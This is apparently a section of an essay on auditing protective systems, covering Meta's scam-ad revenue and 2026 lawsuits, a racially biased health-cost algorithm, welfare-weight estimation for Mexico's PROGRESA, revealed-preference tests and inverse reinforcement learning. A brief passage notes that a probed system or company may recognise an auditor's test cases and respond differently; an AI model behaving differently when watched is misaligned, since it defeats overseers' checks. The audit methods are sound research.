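Removals are a poor measure because they rise both when Meta enforces its rules better and when fraudsters submit more ads. The large fall in reports is more relevant, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users. The documents also describe efforts to make scam ads harder for regulators to find in Meta's public ad library, though Stone said that removing such ads from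 searches also removed them from the platforms. Regularly surveying a random sample of users about money lost to ads would avoid most of these problems.

Even if the number of reports really fell by 58%, Meta could still place a high value on revenue. It could have achieved that decline by removing the scams that earned it little and keeping the lucrative ones. An auditor would need to know how the decline varied with the amount advertisers spent.

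### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

The documents have since become evidence in several lawsuits. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026. Santa Clara County sued in May, alleging false advertising and unfair business practices (Reuters, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*, 2026). In October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state cites the surcharges as a way to charge suspected fraudsters instead of blocking them, and accuses Meta of telling users that it was keeping them safe. Meta told Fortune that the Reuters reporting behind the Santa Clara case "distorts our motives", and that scams are bad for both the company and its users.

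Meta has also had success in court, but on grounds that don't settle what its software was for. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the state claims. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's argument in another case that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content. That argument is reasonable about perfect protection, but it does not cover verification, which Meta did in Taiwan.

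Failing to act on scam ads may soon cost Meta more in Europe. In August, Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, according to Stanciuc's *Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250M* (2026). On 3 December the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it already used verification among other measures, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

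If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on 2025 revenue. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. The maximum European fine would be larger than a full year of that revenue.

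## What can an auditor infer from whom a system selects?

Most protective systems repeatedly prioritise one patient, claimant or account over another, so they leave a longer record of choices than Meta's single 95% threshold. From that record, an auditor may be able to infer what the system's scores predict, which groups its owner favours beyond what their needs explain, and whether its choices fit any stable objective.

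An auditor can infer what a system predicts from its scores and later outcomes. To infer whom the owner favours, the auditor must also know how much difference selection makes to each person. Testing for a stable objective requires still more data, because the auditor needs repeated choices between the same options, where what must be given up for each option is known and varies.

### Comparing a score with rival outcomes

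Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) names the maker as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary.

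The researchers obtained records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For each patient they had the software's score, the costs that followed, and evidence of illness from the number of active chronic conditions and test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

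Sicker patients usually cost more, so a score that predicts cost will also predict illness fairly well. To tell which one a score is designed to predict, an auditor needs a group of patients whose costs are unusually high or low for how sick they are. Black patients were such a group, since they generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely reasons, including transport, childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

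If the score measured illness, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. If it measured cost, they would cost about the same and the Black patients would be sicker. The records matched the second pattern. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

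The software did not use race, so an auditor who read only its list of inputs would have found nothing wrong. But it selected far fewer Black patients than their health warranted. When researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill, the Black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

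Obermeyer and colleagues could confirm their answer because they also knew what the maker had trained the software to predict. An outsider who didn't know this could have reached the same conclusion from scores, bills and medical records.

### Was predicting cost a mistake?

The comparison shows what the software predicted, but not why the maker chose cost. Care management was meant partly to reduce costs, and predicting them was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

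To see what other choices would have done, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
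| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Care management mainly tries to prevent emergency visits and hospital stays, which are the source of avoidable costs. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore have preferred a model that predicted avoidable cost to one that predicted total cost. The avoidable-cost model would also have selected more Black patients. The choice of total cost therefore looks more like industry habit than greed.

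The maker's response is also consistent with a mistake. After the researchers contacted it, the company repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a future version, though a released version would have been stronger evidence of good faith.

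The hospital's doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference between those figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the sickest of those patients would have produced 26.9%. An auditor can use this comparison to separate the effect of the staff's choices from the effect of the software's scores.

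New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the algorithm in 2019, according to a Fierce Healthcare report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers have since used the case to develop methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a technique for choosing the least biased outcome to predict, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. If the technique works elsewhere, auditors may not need a whole hospital's records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examined the case to see how a model's inputs matter when it predicts the wrong outcome. Evidence on how health algorithms affect racial disparities is still fairly limited. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review of the evidence, found 58 relevant studies, but 41 dealt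 only with ways to reduce disparities.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured outcome is harder to detect than other kinds. A model with this bias can pass every accuracy test its maker runs, because the maker tests it against the same faulty measure.

An auditor has a similar problem, because they can only choose among outcomes that somebody has measured. Diagnoses are also a proxy for illness, since patients who see doctors less often may receive fewer diagnoses. The Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the measured one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a conclusion holds for several proxies and under different assumptions about how each relates to the real outcome.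 Obermeyer and colleagues' test results provide such a check.

Hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and comparing scores with outcomes does not test that assumption. A nurse's phone calls may do little for a very ill patient but keep a moderately ill one out of hospital.

### Recovering the weights behind a ranking

A system may put one group first because the group gains more from selection or because the owner favours it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate these explanations. They write the value of selecting person i as

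ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δvᵢ₁ + b₂Δvᵢ₂ + … + a).

Each Δv is how much selection changes one outcome, such as health or income, and each b is that outcome's importance. The constant a is the value of selecting someone regardless of the outcomes. The welfare weight, w, depends on the person's characteristics, x, and measures how much a given benefit counts when that person is selected. People with a higher ΔS rank higher, apart from random error.

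Suppose a benefits agency can check only some claims for fraud, and the money it recovers is the only benefit, so that b is 1 and a is 0. A check on group A recovers €100 on average, and a check on group B recovers €200. If the agency ranks A first, then

w(A) × 100 > w(B) × 200,

so A's weight must be more than twice B's. The agency is acting as though €1 from A were worth more than €2 from B, which a wish to save money can't explain. In this setting a high weight is bad for the group, because it means more scrutiny than the recovered money justifies. If the agency ranks B first, A's weight must be less than twice B's. That is compatible with equal weights, so the ranking would be no evidence of bias against B.

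With many people and several outcomes, the auditor first estimates how selection changes each outcome for people with different characteristics, ideally using a randomised trial. The auditor then looks for the values of w, b and a that make the observed ranking most likely, treating the ranking as a series of picks. The top person is picked from the whole group, the next from everyone left, and so on. At each pick, a person's chance of being picked is exp(ΔS) divided by the sum of exp(ΔS) for everyone still available.

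The second step fails if w can depend on every characteristic that affects the benefit, because the weights could then explain the ranking even with every b set to zero. The method therefore needs at least one characteristic that changes how much selection achieves but that the owner has no reason to care about in itself. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. For the benefits agency, the characteristic might be whether a claimant's former employer reports wages weekly or quarterly, which could affect how much a check recovers but is hardly a reason to favour or dislike anyone. The auditor can then see whether the ranking follows the benefits among people with the same weight.

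### Did PROGRESA favour indigenous households?

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began paying poor households in 1997. The payments averaged about $20 a month and depended on school attendance and visits to the doctor. Although PROGRESA was not designed to detect risk, it produced the data the method requires. It ranked households by a poverty score. It also randomly assigned 320 villages to start in 1998 and another 186 to wait until 2000, which let researchers measure the effects of the payments.

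The researchers looked at consumption, young children's sick days and missed days of school. They let the weight w depend on income, household size, indigenous status and the age and education of the head of the household. Their exclusion restriction was that finer details of who lived in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, could affect the benefit but not the weight.

Indigenous households ranked much higher than otherwise similar households. Their coefficient in the ranking was 0.606 on a logarithmic scale. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), the researchers' summary, describes this as about 60% higher. The ranking alone does not establish ethnic favouritism, because the payments also did more for indigenous households, particularly for their consumption. After accounting for these larger benefits, the researchers estimated a weight for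 indigenous households of −0.174 on the same scale, roughly a sixth lower than for other households.

This result is easier to understand if we calculate the rankings that other objectives would have produced. A positive number in the table means that a characteristic moves a household up the ranking.

| Objective | Indigenous | Income (log) |
|---|---|---|
| PROGRESA's actual ranking | 0.606 | −0.237 |
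| Same outcomes, equal weight for every household | 1.987 | −0.183 |
| Consumption only | 2.372 | −0.375 |
| School attendance only | −0.114 | 0.303 |

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households much lower than it would have if it had given every household equal weight. It also favoured poorer households, whereas administrators who cared only about school attendance would have put richer ones first. An auditor can test rival objectives for a protective system in the same way, by working out whom each objective would select and comparing the results with the system's actual selections.

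The estimated importance of each outcome is easier to misread. PROGRESA's documents emphasised children's health and education, but health and schooling together account for less than 1% of the value that the method attributes to the programme. Consumption accounts for about 45%, and the payment itself, regardless of its effects, for 55%. For outcomes that families choose themselves, such as health and schooling, the method estimates only how far the programme's priorities differ from the families'. A value near zero could therefore mean that administrators cared about children's health as much as parents did, and does not establish that their stated concern was a pretext.

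The method can also show whether priorities changed. When Mexico revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight for indigenous households became slightly positive, at 0.062. The researchers got almost the same figure, 0.065, when they asked Mexican residents in 2023 how such a programme should rank households. According to VoxDev, campaign groups could run these "value audits" without a policymaker's permission. They would still need an estimate of who benefits, which only a company or agency may be able to supply.

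### When a weight reflects something else

The benefits agency may look biased because the auditor has missed part of what a check achieves. Suppose each check on group A also deters €150 of further fraud. A check on A is then worth €250, against €200 for B, so the agency can rank A first without giving it extra weight. The agency can also look biased if checks require different amounts of resources, because the basic method assumes that every selection requires the same amount. If a check on B takes three times as long, the agency recovers more per hour from A.

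PROGRESA's results depended on such choices. When the researchers left consumption out, the weights looked much like the raw ranking, including its apparent favouritism. The weight for indigenous households also turned positive when they measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still small compared with what the ranking alone suggested. The finding that larger benefits explain much of the priority for indigenous households is therefore firmer than the finding that PROGRESA undervalued them.

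An auditor using this method can also mistake an error for a preference. If the agency wrongly believes that a check on A recovers €250, it will rank A first even if it cares about both groups equally. The auditor will then calculate that A's weight is more than twice B's, because the calculation uses actual recoveries, not the agency's estimates. Showing the agency the real figures would help distinguish an error from a preference, although an agency that keeps its ranking may have a reason the auditor has not measured.

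If an agency discriminates by race but the auditor's model omits race, the auditor may infer a preference about income instead, because race and income are correlated. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including characteristics that might raise concerns about bias, as well as those the owner admits to using.

Auditors of fraud software usually don't know what would have happened if the agency had checked somebody else. The agency could supply this information by checking a small random sample of claims alongside those the software flags. These checks would show how much an ordinary check recovers from each group and reveal some of the fraud the software misses.

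### Does any stable objective fit?

The search for weights will produce a best-fitting set even if the owner has no consistent priorities. Economists have a separate test for consistency, which uses the way choices change with prices. Suppose that on several occasions a buyer faces prices p and chooses a bundle of goods x. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, links these choices to an objective. In the version given by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, the following statements are equivalent:

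- There is an objective, increasing in every good, for which each chosen bundle was the best the buyer could afford.
- There are numbers uₖ and positive numbers λₖ, one of each per occasion, such that uₛ ≤ uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) for every pair of occasions s and k.
- The choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

In the inequality, uₖ is the value of the bundle chosen on occasion k, λₖ is the value of a little more budget, and pₖ·x is the cost of bundle x at that occasion's prices. The axiom rules out circular choices. A buyer who picks one bundle when another costs no more reveals that the chosen one is at least as good. If a chain of such choices ranks bundle 1 at least as high as bundle n, the axiom requires that bundle 1 did not cost less than bundle n when the buyer chose bundle n. Otherwise, that choice would reveal a strict preference for bundle n over bundle 1, which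 would contradict the ranking.

A protective system's staff have limited time, which can be treated like a shopper's limited money. Suppose a bank's fraud team handles customer cases, which protect people who would bear the loss themselves, and bank cases, which recover the bank's own money. The staff hours a case takes serve as its price, and the total hours serve as the budget. Each pair in the table gives customer cases first and bank cases second.

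| Month | Hours per case | Cases handled | Hours used | Hours needed for the other month's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| February | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |

In January the team handled four customer cases and one bank case (4, 1), which took 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9 hours. One customer case and four bank cases (1, 4) would have taken six, leaving three hours for more work. If more cases of either kind are better, the team must have strictly preferred (4, 1) to (1, 4). In February it spent nine hours on (1, 4) when (4, 1) would have taken six, which implies the opposite preference. These choices violate the axiom, so no stable objective that favors more cases of either kind can explain them.

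If the team swaps its choices, handling (1, 4) in January and (4, 1) in February, it does more of whichever work takes less time that month. Each month's work takes six hours, and the other month's mix would have taken nine, more than the team had. Neither choice reveals a preference over the other, so the contradiction disappears.

### What passing the test leaves open

Passing the test shows only that at least one objective fits the choices. If c is the number of customer cases and b the number of bank cases, the swapped choices fit a team that maximises √c + √b, but they also fit one that maximises the smaller of 2c + b and c + 2b. These two teams would act differently if customer cases came to take three hours each, bank cases still took one, and there were 12 hours to fill. The first team would handle one customer case and nine bank cases, while the second would handle 12 bank cases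 and no customer cases. An auditor therefore can't tell from the January and February choices whether the team would still protect customers if their cases took longer.

The two months rule out some simpler objectives. In January, a team that cared only about customers would have used its six hours on three customer cases, and a team that cared only about the bank's money would have used them on six bank cases. More months with different hours per case would narrow the possibilities further. Some ambiguity would remain, because rescaling an objective without changing its order, for example by doubling every value, leaves all the choices the same. This is harmless, since the rescaled objectives also predict the same future behaviour.

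The test works only if relative prices change. A team whose customer cases always take twice as long as its bank cases can't violate the axiom, however erratic its choices are. Auditors can sometimes vary the prices themselves. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to an enemy radar that adapts to its targets. The observer's manoeuvres set the price of tracking, and the radar's response is the resources it devotes to the target. An auditor of a fraud team could similarly submit test cases that take more or less time to investigate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that a radar that detects the probing may deliberately respond badly to confuse the observer. A company that recognised an auditor's test cases could likewise treat them differently.

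Hours per case are also only an approximate price. Overtime may make the tenth hour more expensive than the first, and some tasks may need a specialist who is available only on certain days. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) describe an extension of Afriat's theorem to budgets that aren't simple sums of price times quantity, so an auditor who knows these limits can still run the test. It is harder to deal with a team that decides how long to spend on each case, because the supposed price is then part of its choice.

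A failed test needs as careful a reading as a passed one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that errors in the data can produce violations even if the system maximises something, and they propose a statistical test that allows for such errors. The cases may also have changed from month to month. If customer cases took longer in January because they involved larger losses, January and February cases were different goods, and the team may have been consistent.

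Another possibility, and perhaps the most interesting to an auditor, is that the team's priorities really changed. If its choices satisfy the axiom before a new bonus scheme and again after it, but not when the auditor combines the two periods, the scheme may have changed the team's objective, which could be evidence of metric drift. Each period has to be long enough that inconsistent choices would probably fail the test, because a single month's choice can't violate the axiom on its own.

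The theorem also assumes that one month's selections don't affect the next month's cases, but a fraud team that shuts down a criminal network in January will have fewer cases in February. When each decision affects the next, an auditor needs inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a sequence of actions.

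## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover a system's objective?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program, to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers that reward from the agent's actions, so it suits systems like the bank's fraud team, whose decisions in one month affect its cases in the next.

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The state is everything relevant about the present, such as the fraud team's open cases and the evidence in each. The action is what the team does next, such as freezing an account. Transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each new state after each action, and the reward function assigns a number to every step. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so next week's reward counts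 γ times as much as this week's, and the following week's counts γ² times as much. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is known and the task is to find the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the opposite problem of finding the reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe what the observer has as a decision process with the reward function missing.

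The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell identified, is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. They suggested choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the observer a single reward function but doesn't guarantee that it is the correct one.

### Learning what taxi drivers want

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a version of inverse reinforcement learning that allows for imperfect behaviour. They tested it on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks.

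The researchers chose features that might matter to a driver and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of slow road and the number of hard left turns. A route's reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by an unknown weight.

They then assumed that better routes are exponentially more likely. If f is a route's list of counts and θ the list of weights, the probability of the route is

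P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the routes the driver could have taken. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would reproduce the drivers' average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it builds in no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

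To fit the weights, the computer compares how often features such as hard left turns appear in the model's routes and in the drivers' routes. If the model's routes contain more hard left turns on average, the computer increases the penalty for them and repeats the comparison until the averages match.

Finally, the researchers, who had fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips, tested it on 7,403 others. Given only the start and destination, the route the model gave the highest probability covered 79% of the distance the driver travelled, on average. The fastest route covered 72%. Getting there as fast as possible is a plausible stated purpose for a taxi, so the test is a small example in which an inferred objective predicted behaviour better than a plausible stated one, on trips that neither had been fitted to.

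However, good predictions do not prove that the weights are right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. This is enough for an engineer who wants a robot to copy a driver, but an auditor needs the reward function itself.

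### A moderation system with one decision

The same method becomes simple arithmetic when a system's decisions don't affect later ones. Suppose a moderation system either removes or keeps each post. An auditor scores each post for harm and engagement, and assumes that the reward for removing it, minus the reward for keeping it, is a × harm − b × engagement. Under the exponential assumption, this difference equals the log-odds of removal, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of removal.

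In the invented records, the system removes 95% of posts with harm 4 and engagement 1, but only 27% of posts with harm 4 and engagement 5. Therefore

4a − b = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944
4a − 5b = ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.995.

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper gives 4b = 3.939, so b is about 0.98, which makes a about 0.98 too. The system acts as though one point of engagement made up for one point of harm. It would remove half of the posts whose harm and engagement are equal, and each extra point of engagement cuts the odds of removal by about 63%.

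The ratio of a to b describes the system's priorities. A system with the same priorities but less random variation would have larger values for both, so the absolute size of a and b describes how consistent the system is. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an auditor who misjudges the amount of randomness in such a model only rescales the reward, which doesn't change the priorities.

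Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so finding one is no evidence that the model is right. The estimate of a is also very weak, because every post in the data has a harm score of 4 and the auditor has assumed that the formula has no constant term. If it has one, c, the auditor can infer only that 4a + c is about 3.93. A system with a = 0 and c = 3.93 would fit the records exactly as well, but it would ignore harm and remove any post that was not engaging enough.

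Auditors can distinguish between the two models by testing the system on new cases. For harmless posts with engagement 1, the original model predicts that the system removes 27%, while the model that leaves out harm predicts 95%.

The estimate of b does not depend on the constant, but it can be biased because posts that stay up longer collect more engagement. The auditor should therefore use the engagement that the platform predicted before it made the decision. Even then, a positive b does not prove a revenue motive. Moderators might hesitate to remove a popular post because many people are talking in the comments. The auditor could add expected advertising revenue as a separate feature and check whether it predicts removals better than engagement does.

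### When a decision has later effects

A bank's fraud team can freeze a suspicious account now or watch it for a week to find accomplices. Suppose it freezes 27% of these accounts and watches the rest, so the log-odds of watching are about 1. An auditor using the one-step method would conclude that the team gets more reward from letting a fraud continue than from stopping it.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains what the log-odds measure in this setting. They equal the difference between the two actions' long-run values, where the long-run value of action a in state s is

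Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E[V(s′)] is the reward the agent can expect from then on. The auditor can infer the total from the agent's behaviour, but then has to work out how much of it is immediate.

Suppose the case ends next week, and watching the account leaves the team 4 units better off by then. If γ is 0.9, the later benefit is worth 3.6 today, so the immediate reward for watching rather than freezing must be 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, which means the team dislikes this week's losses but accepts them to make a bigger catch later. If γ is 0.5, the immediate reward is −1, and if γ is 0.2, it is +0.2. The same records can therefore fit a team that minds the losses a lot or one that doesn't mind them at all, depending on a discount factor that probably nobody recorded.

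### Different rewards, same behaviour

A constant reward is the simplest example of the ambiguity that concerned Ng and Russell. If every outcome is worth the same, any action the system takes is optimal. The exponential assumption removes this particular ambiguity because it implies that a moderation system with a constant reward would remove half the posts in every group, and the figures of 95% and 27% contradict that.

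Another kind of ambiguity survives the exponential assumption. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rewrite a reward function without changing which policy is best. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of each state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a long sequence, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. Engineers use this method to speed up training by rewarding an agent for progress as well as success.

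This makes an auditor's job harder. Suppose a platform flags suspicious accounts, and each week it bans a flagged account, clears it or leaves it flagged. The two reward functions below lead to the same behaviour when γ is 0.9 per week. Giving flagged accounts a potential of 10 and all others zero turns the ban-based function into the flag-based one.

| Step | Ban-based reward | Flag-based reward |
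|---|---|---|
| Flag an account | 0 | 9 |
| Leave it flagged for another week | 0 | −1 |
| Clear it | 0 | −10 |
| Ban it | 5 | −5 |

Flagging an account and banning it a week later is worth 4.5 under both the ban-based reward (0.9 × 5) and the flag-based one (9 − 0.9 × 5). Flagging an account and leaving it flagged forever is worth zero under both. Yet the ban-based column seems to describe a platform that wants to get rid of fraudsters, and the flag-based column one that wants to report many flags and keep its customers. An auditor who saw only the flag-based column might report metric drift.

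Kang proves that shaping also leaves noisy, exponential behaviour unchanged, and cites a theorem that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity in the reward if the auditor knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an exception, since the reward could be anything in cases that never arise.

Two equivalent rewards can lead to different behavior when conditions change. If new managers care less about the future and γ falls to 0.5, the penalty for a ban under the flag-based reward is 5, while the total penalty for leaving an account flagged forever is only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. The platform would stop banning people, whereas under the ban-based reward it would carry on as before.

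Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Under all three standard models of behaviour, one that assumes perfect choices and two that allow for noise, a reward inferred in one setting may give the wrong policy if the discount factor or transition probabilities change. Even a tiny change can be enough. Suppose half of all bans lead to a complaint, and the average reward for a ban is 2. Every ban could be worth 2, or a ban could be worth 1,000 with a complaint and −996 without one. If complaints rise from 50% to 51% of bans, the average stays at 2 in the first case but rises to about 22 in the second. This is a worst case, and an auditor who considers only rewards of a plausible size can rule out most such examples.

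Economists usually choose among equivalent rewards by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Their long-standing model, called "dynamic discrete choice", is mathematically the same as the one in exponential IRL. In his 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the economist John Rust fixed the reward for replacement, because the model included the cost of a new engine. Once one action's reward is known, all the others can be calculated if the discount factor and transition probabilities are right.

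An auditor could do the same with an action whose cost appears in financial records, such as a manual review. Fixing a reward for convenience is riskier. In the table, assuming that clearing an account costs nothing produces the ban-based column, and assuming that it costs 10 produces the flag-based one.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

All these methods assume that the system pursues its goal competently, apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer who sees the agent's policy, π, has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

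For any reward function at all, some planner will produce the observed policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always behave in the observed way. The moderation system, for instance, could be any of the following:

- It values engagement as much as it dislikes harm, and it pursues both competently.
- It cares only about harm, but its classifier underestimates the harm of a post by one point for each point of engagement.
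- It wants harmful posts to stay up and engaging posts to come down, and it reliably does the opposite of what it wants.
- It has no goal and follows a fixed habit.

Each of these produces removal rates of 95% and 27%. Watching the system in more places would not help, because every planner in the list could keep making the same mistakes there.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to deal with this kind of problem, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of a reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program, so the third explanation in the list is about as simple as the explanation it reverses. Explanations built directly from the behaviour, such as "it wants to do exactly what it does", are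 among the simplest. A realistic account of an agent's biases probably needs a longer program, though they support this claim mainly with qualitative arguments about human psychology.

If a moderation team removes harmful posts every day, nobody would seriously propose that it wants the posts to stay up and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they would point out that rejecting this explanation depends on an assumption about what agents are like, which does not come from the team's behaviour. They call such assumptions "normative" and think people share enough of them to judge one another's motives fairly consistently.

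The absurd explanations are not much of a problem for auditors. It is harder to tell whether a system values engagement, which would be another objective, or underestimates the harm of engaging posts by mistake, because both are plausible. Auditors have an advantage over someone trying to infer what a person wants, since they may be able to inspect parts of the planner. If the classifier's recorded harm scores are accurate for engaging posts and the system keeps those posts anyway, misjudged harm is not the explanation. If the scores are too low, the auditor can correct them and see whether the system then removes the posts.

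### How wrong can the assumptions be?

An auditor who relies on assumptions about a system's competence needs to know which errors in them are dangerous. According to Skalse and Abate, a method that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error in that assumption. The noisy models tolerate a wrong noise level, as in the moderation example, but they can give badly wrong results if the auditor's discount factor or transition probabilities are slightly off.

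Even the form of the noise can affect the result. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If a driver chooses at random among whole routes, each gets a third of the trips. If the driver chooses at random at each junction, the route with its own first turn gets half, and the others get a quarter each. An auditor who assumed junction-by-junction choices and saw an even split would wrongly conclude that the driver disliked the route with its own first turn.

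Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they look like preferences. If a classifier regularly fails to recognise threats written in slang, an auditor whose model allows only for random noise will infer that the platform favours slang. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. An auditor who has measured the classifier's accuracy on different kinds of post can therefore expect better results, even with an imperfect model.

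### Narrowing down the possible rewards

Watching a system in different environments removes some of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities can recover the reward, apart from harmless rescaling. No auditor will have that much data, but a few well-chosen environments may be enough to separate the rewards that matter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. One layout leaves strictly more rewards possible than the other, so even unlimited feedback in the wrong environment can leave the reward ambiguous.

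For a protective system, the environments could be places or periods with different laws, such as Taiwan before and after it threatened to fine Meta. For the flags and bans, the end of a contract might help, because a contractor that is about to lose the work has less reason to care about later weeks. If it stopped banning flagged accounts, the flag-based reward would become more likely. The comparison is valid only if the objective stays the same in both environments, and a new law may change what managers want as well as what it costs them to get it.

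Classical IRL is passive, as Krishnamurthy notes, but an auditor can also submit test cases, as in the revealed-preference tests. The moderation auditor could submit harmless posts with low engagement, for which the two models predicted removal rates of 27% and 95%. A convincing post with high engagement would be harder to submit, because the auditor would need the platform's cooperation or a crowd of fake users.

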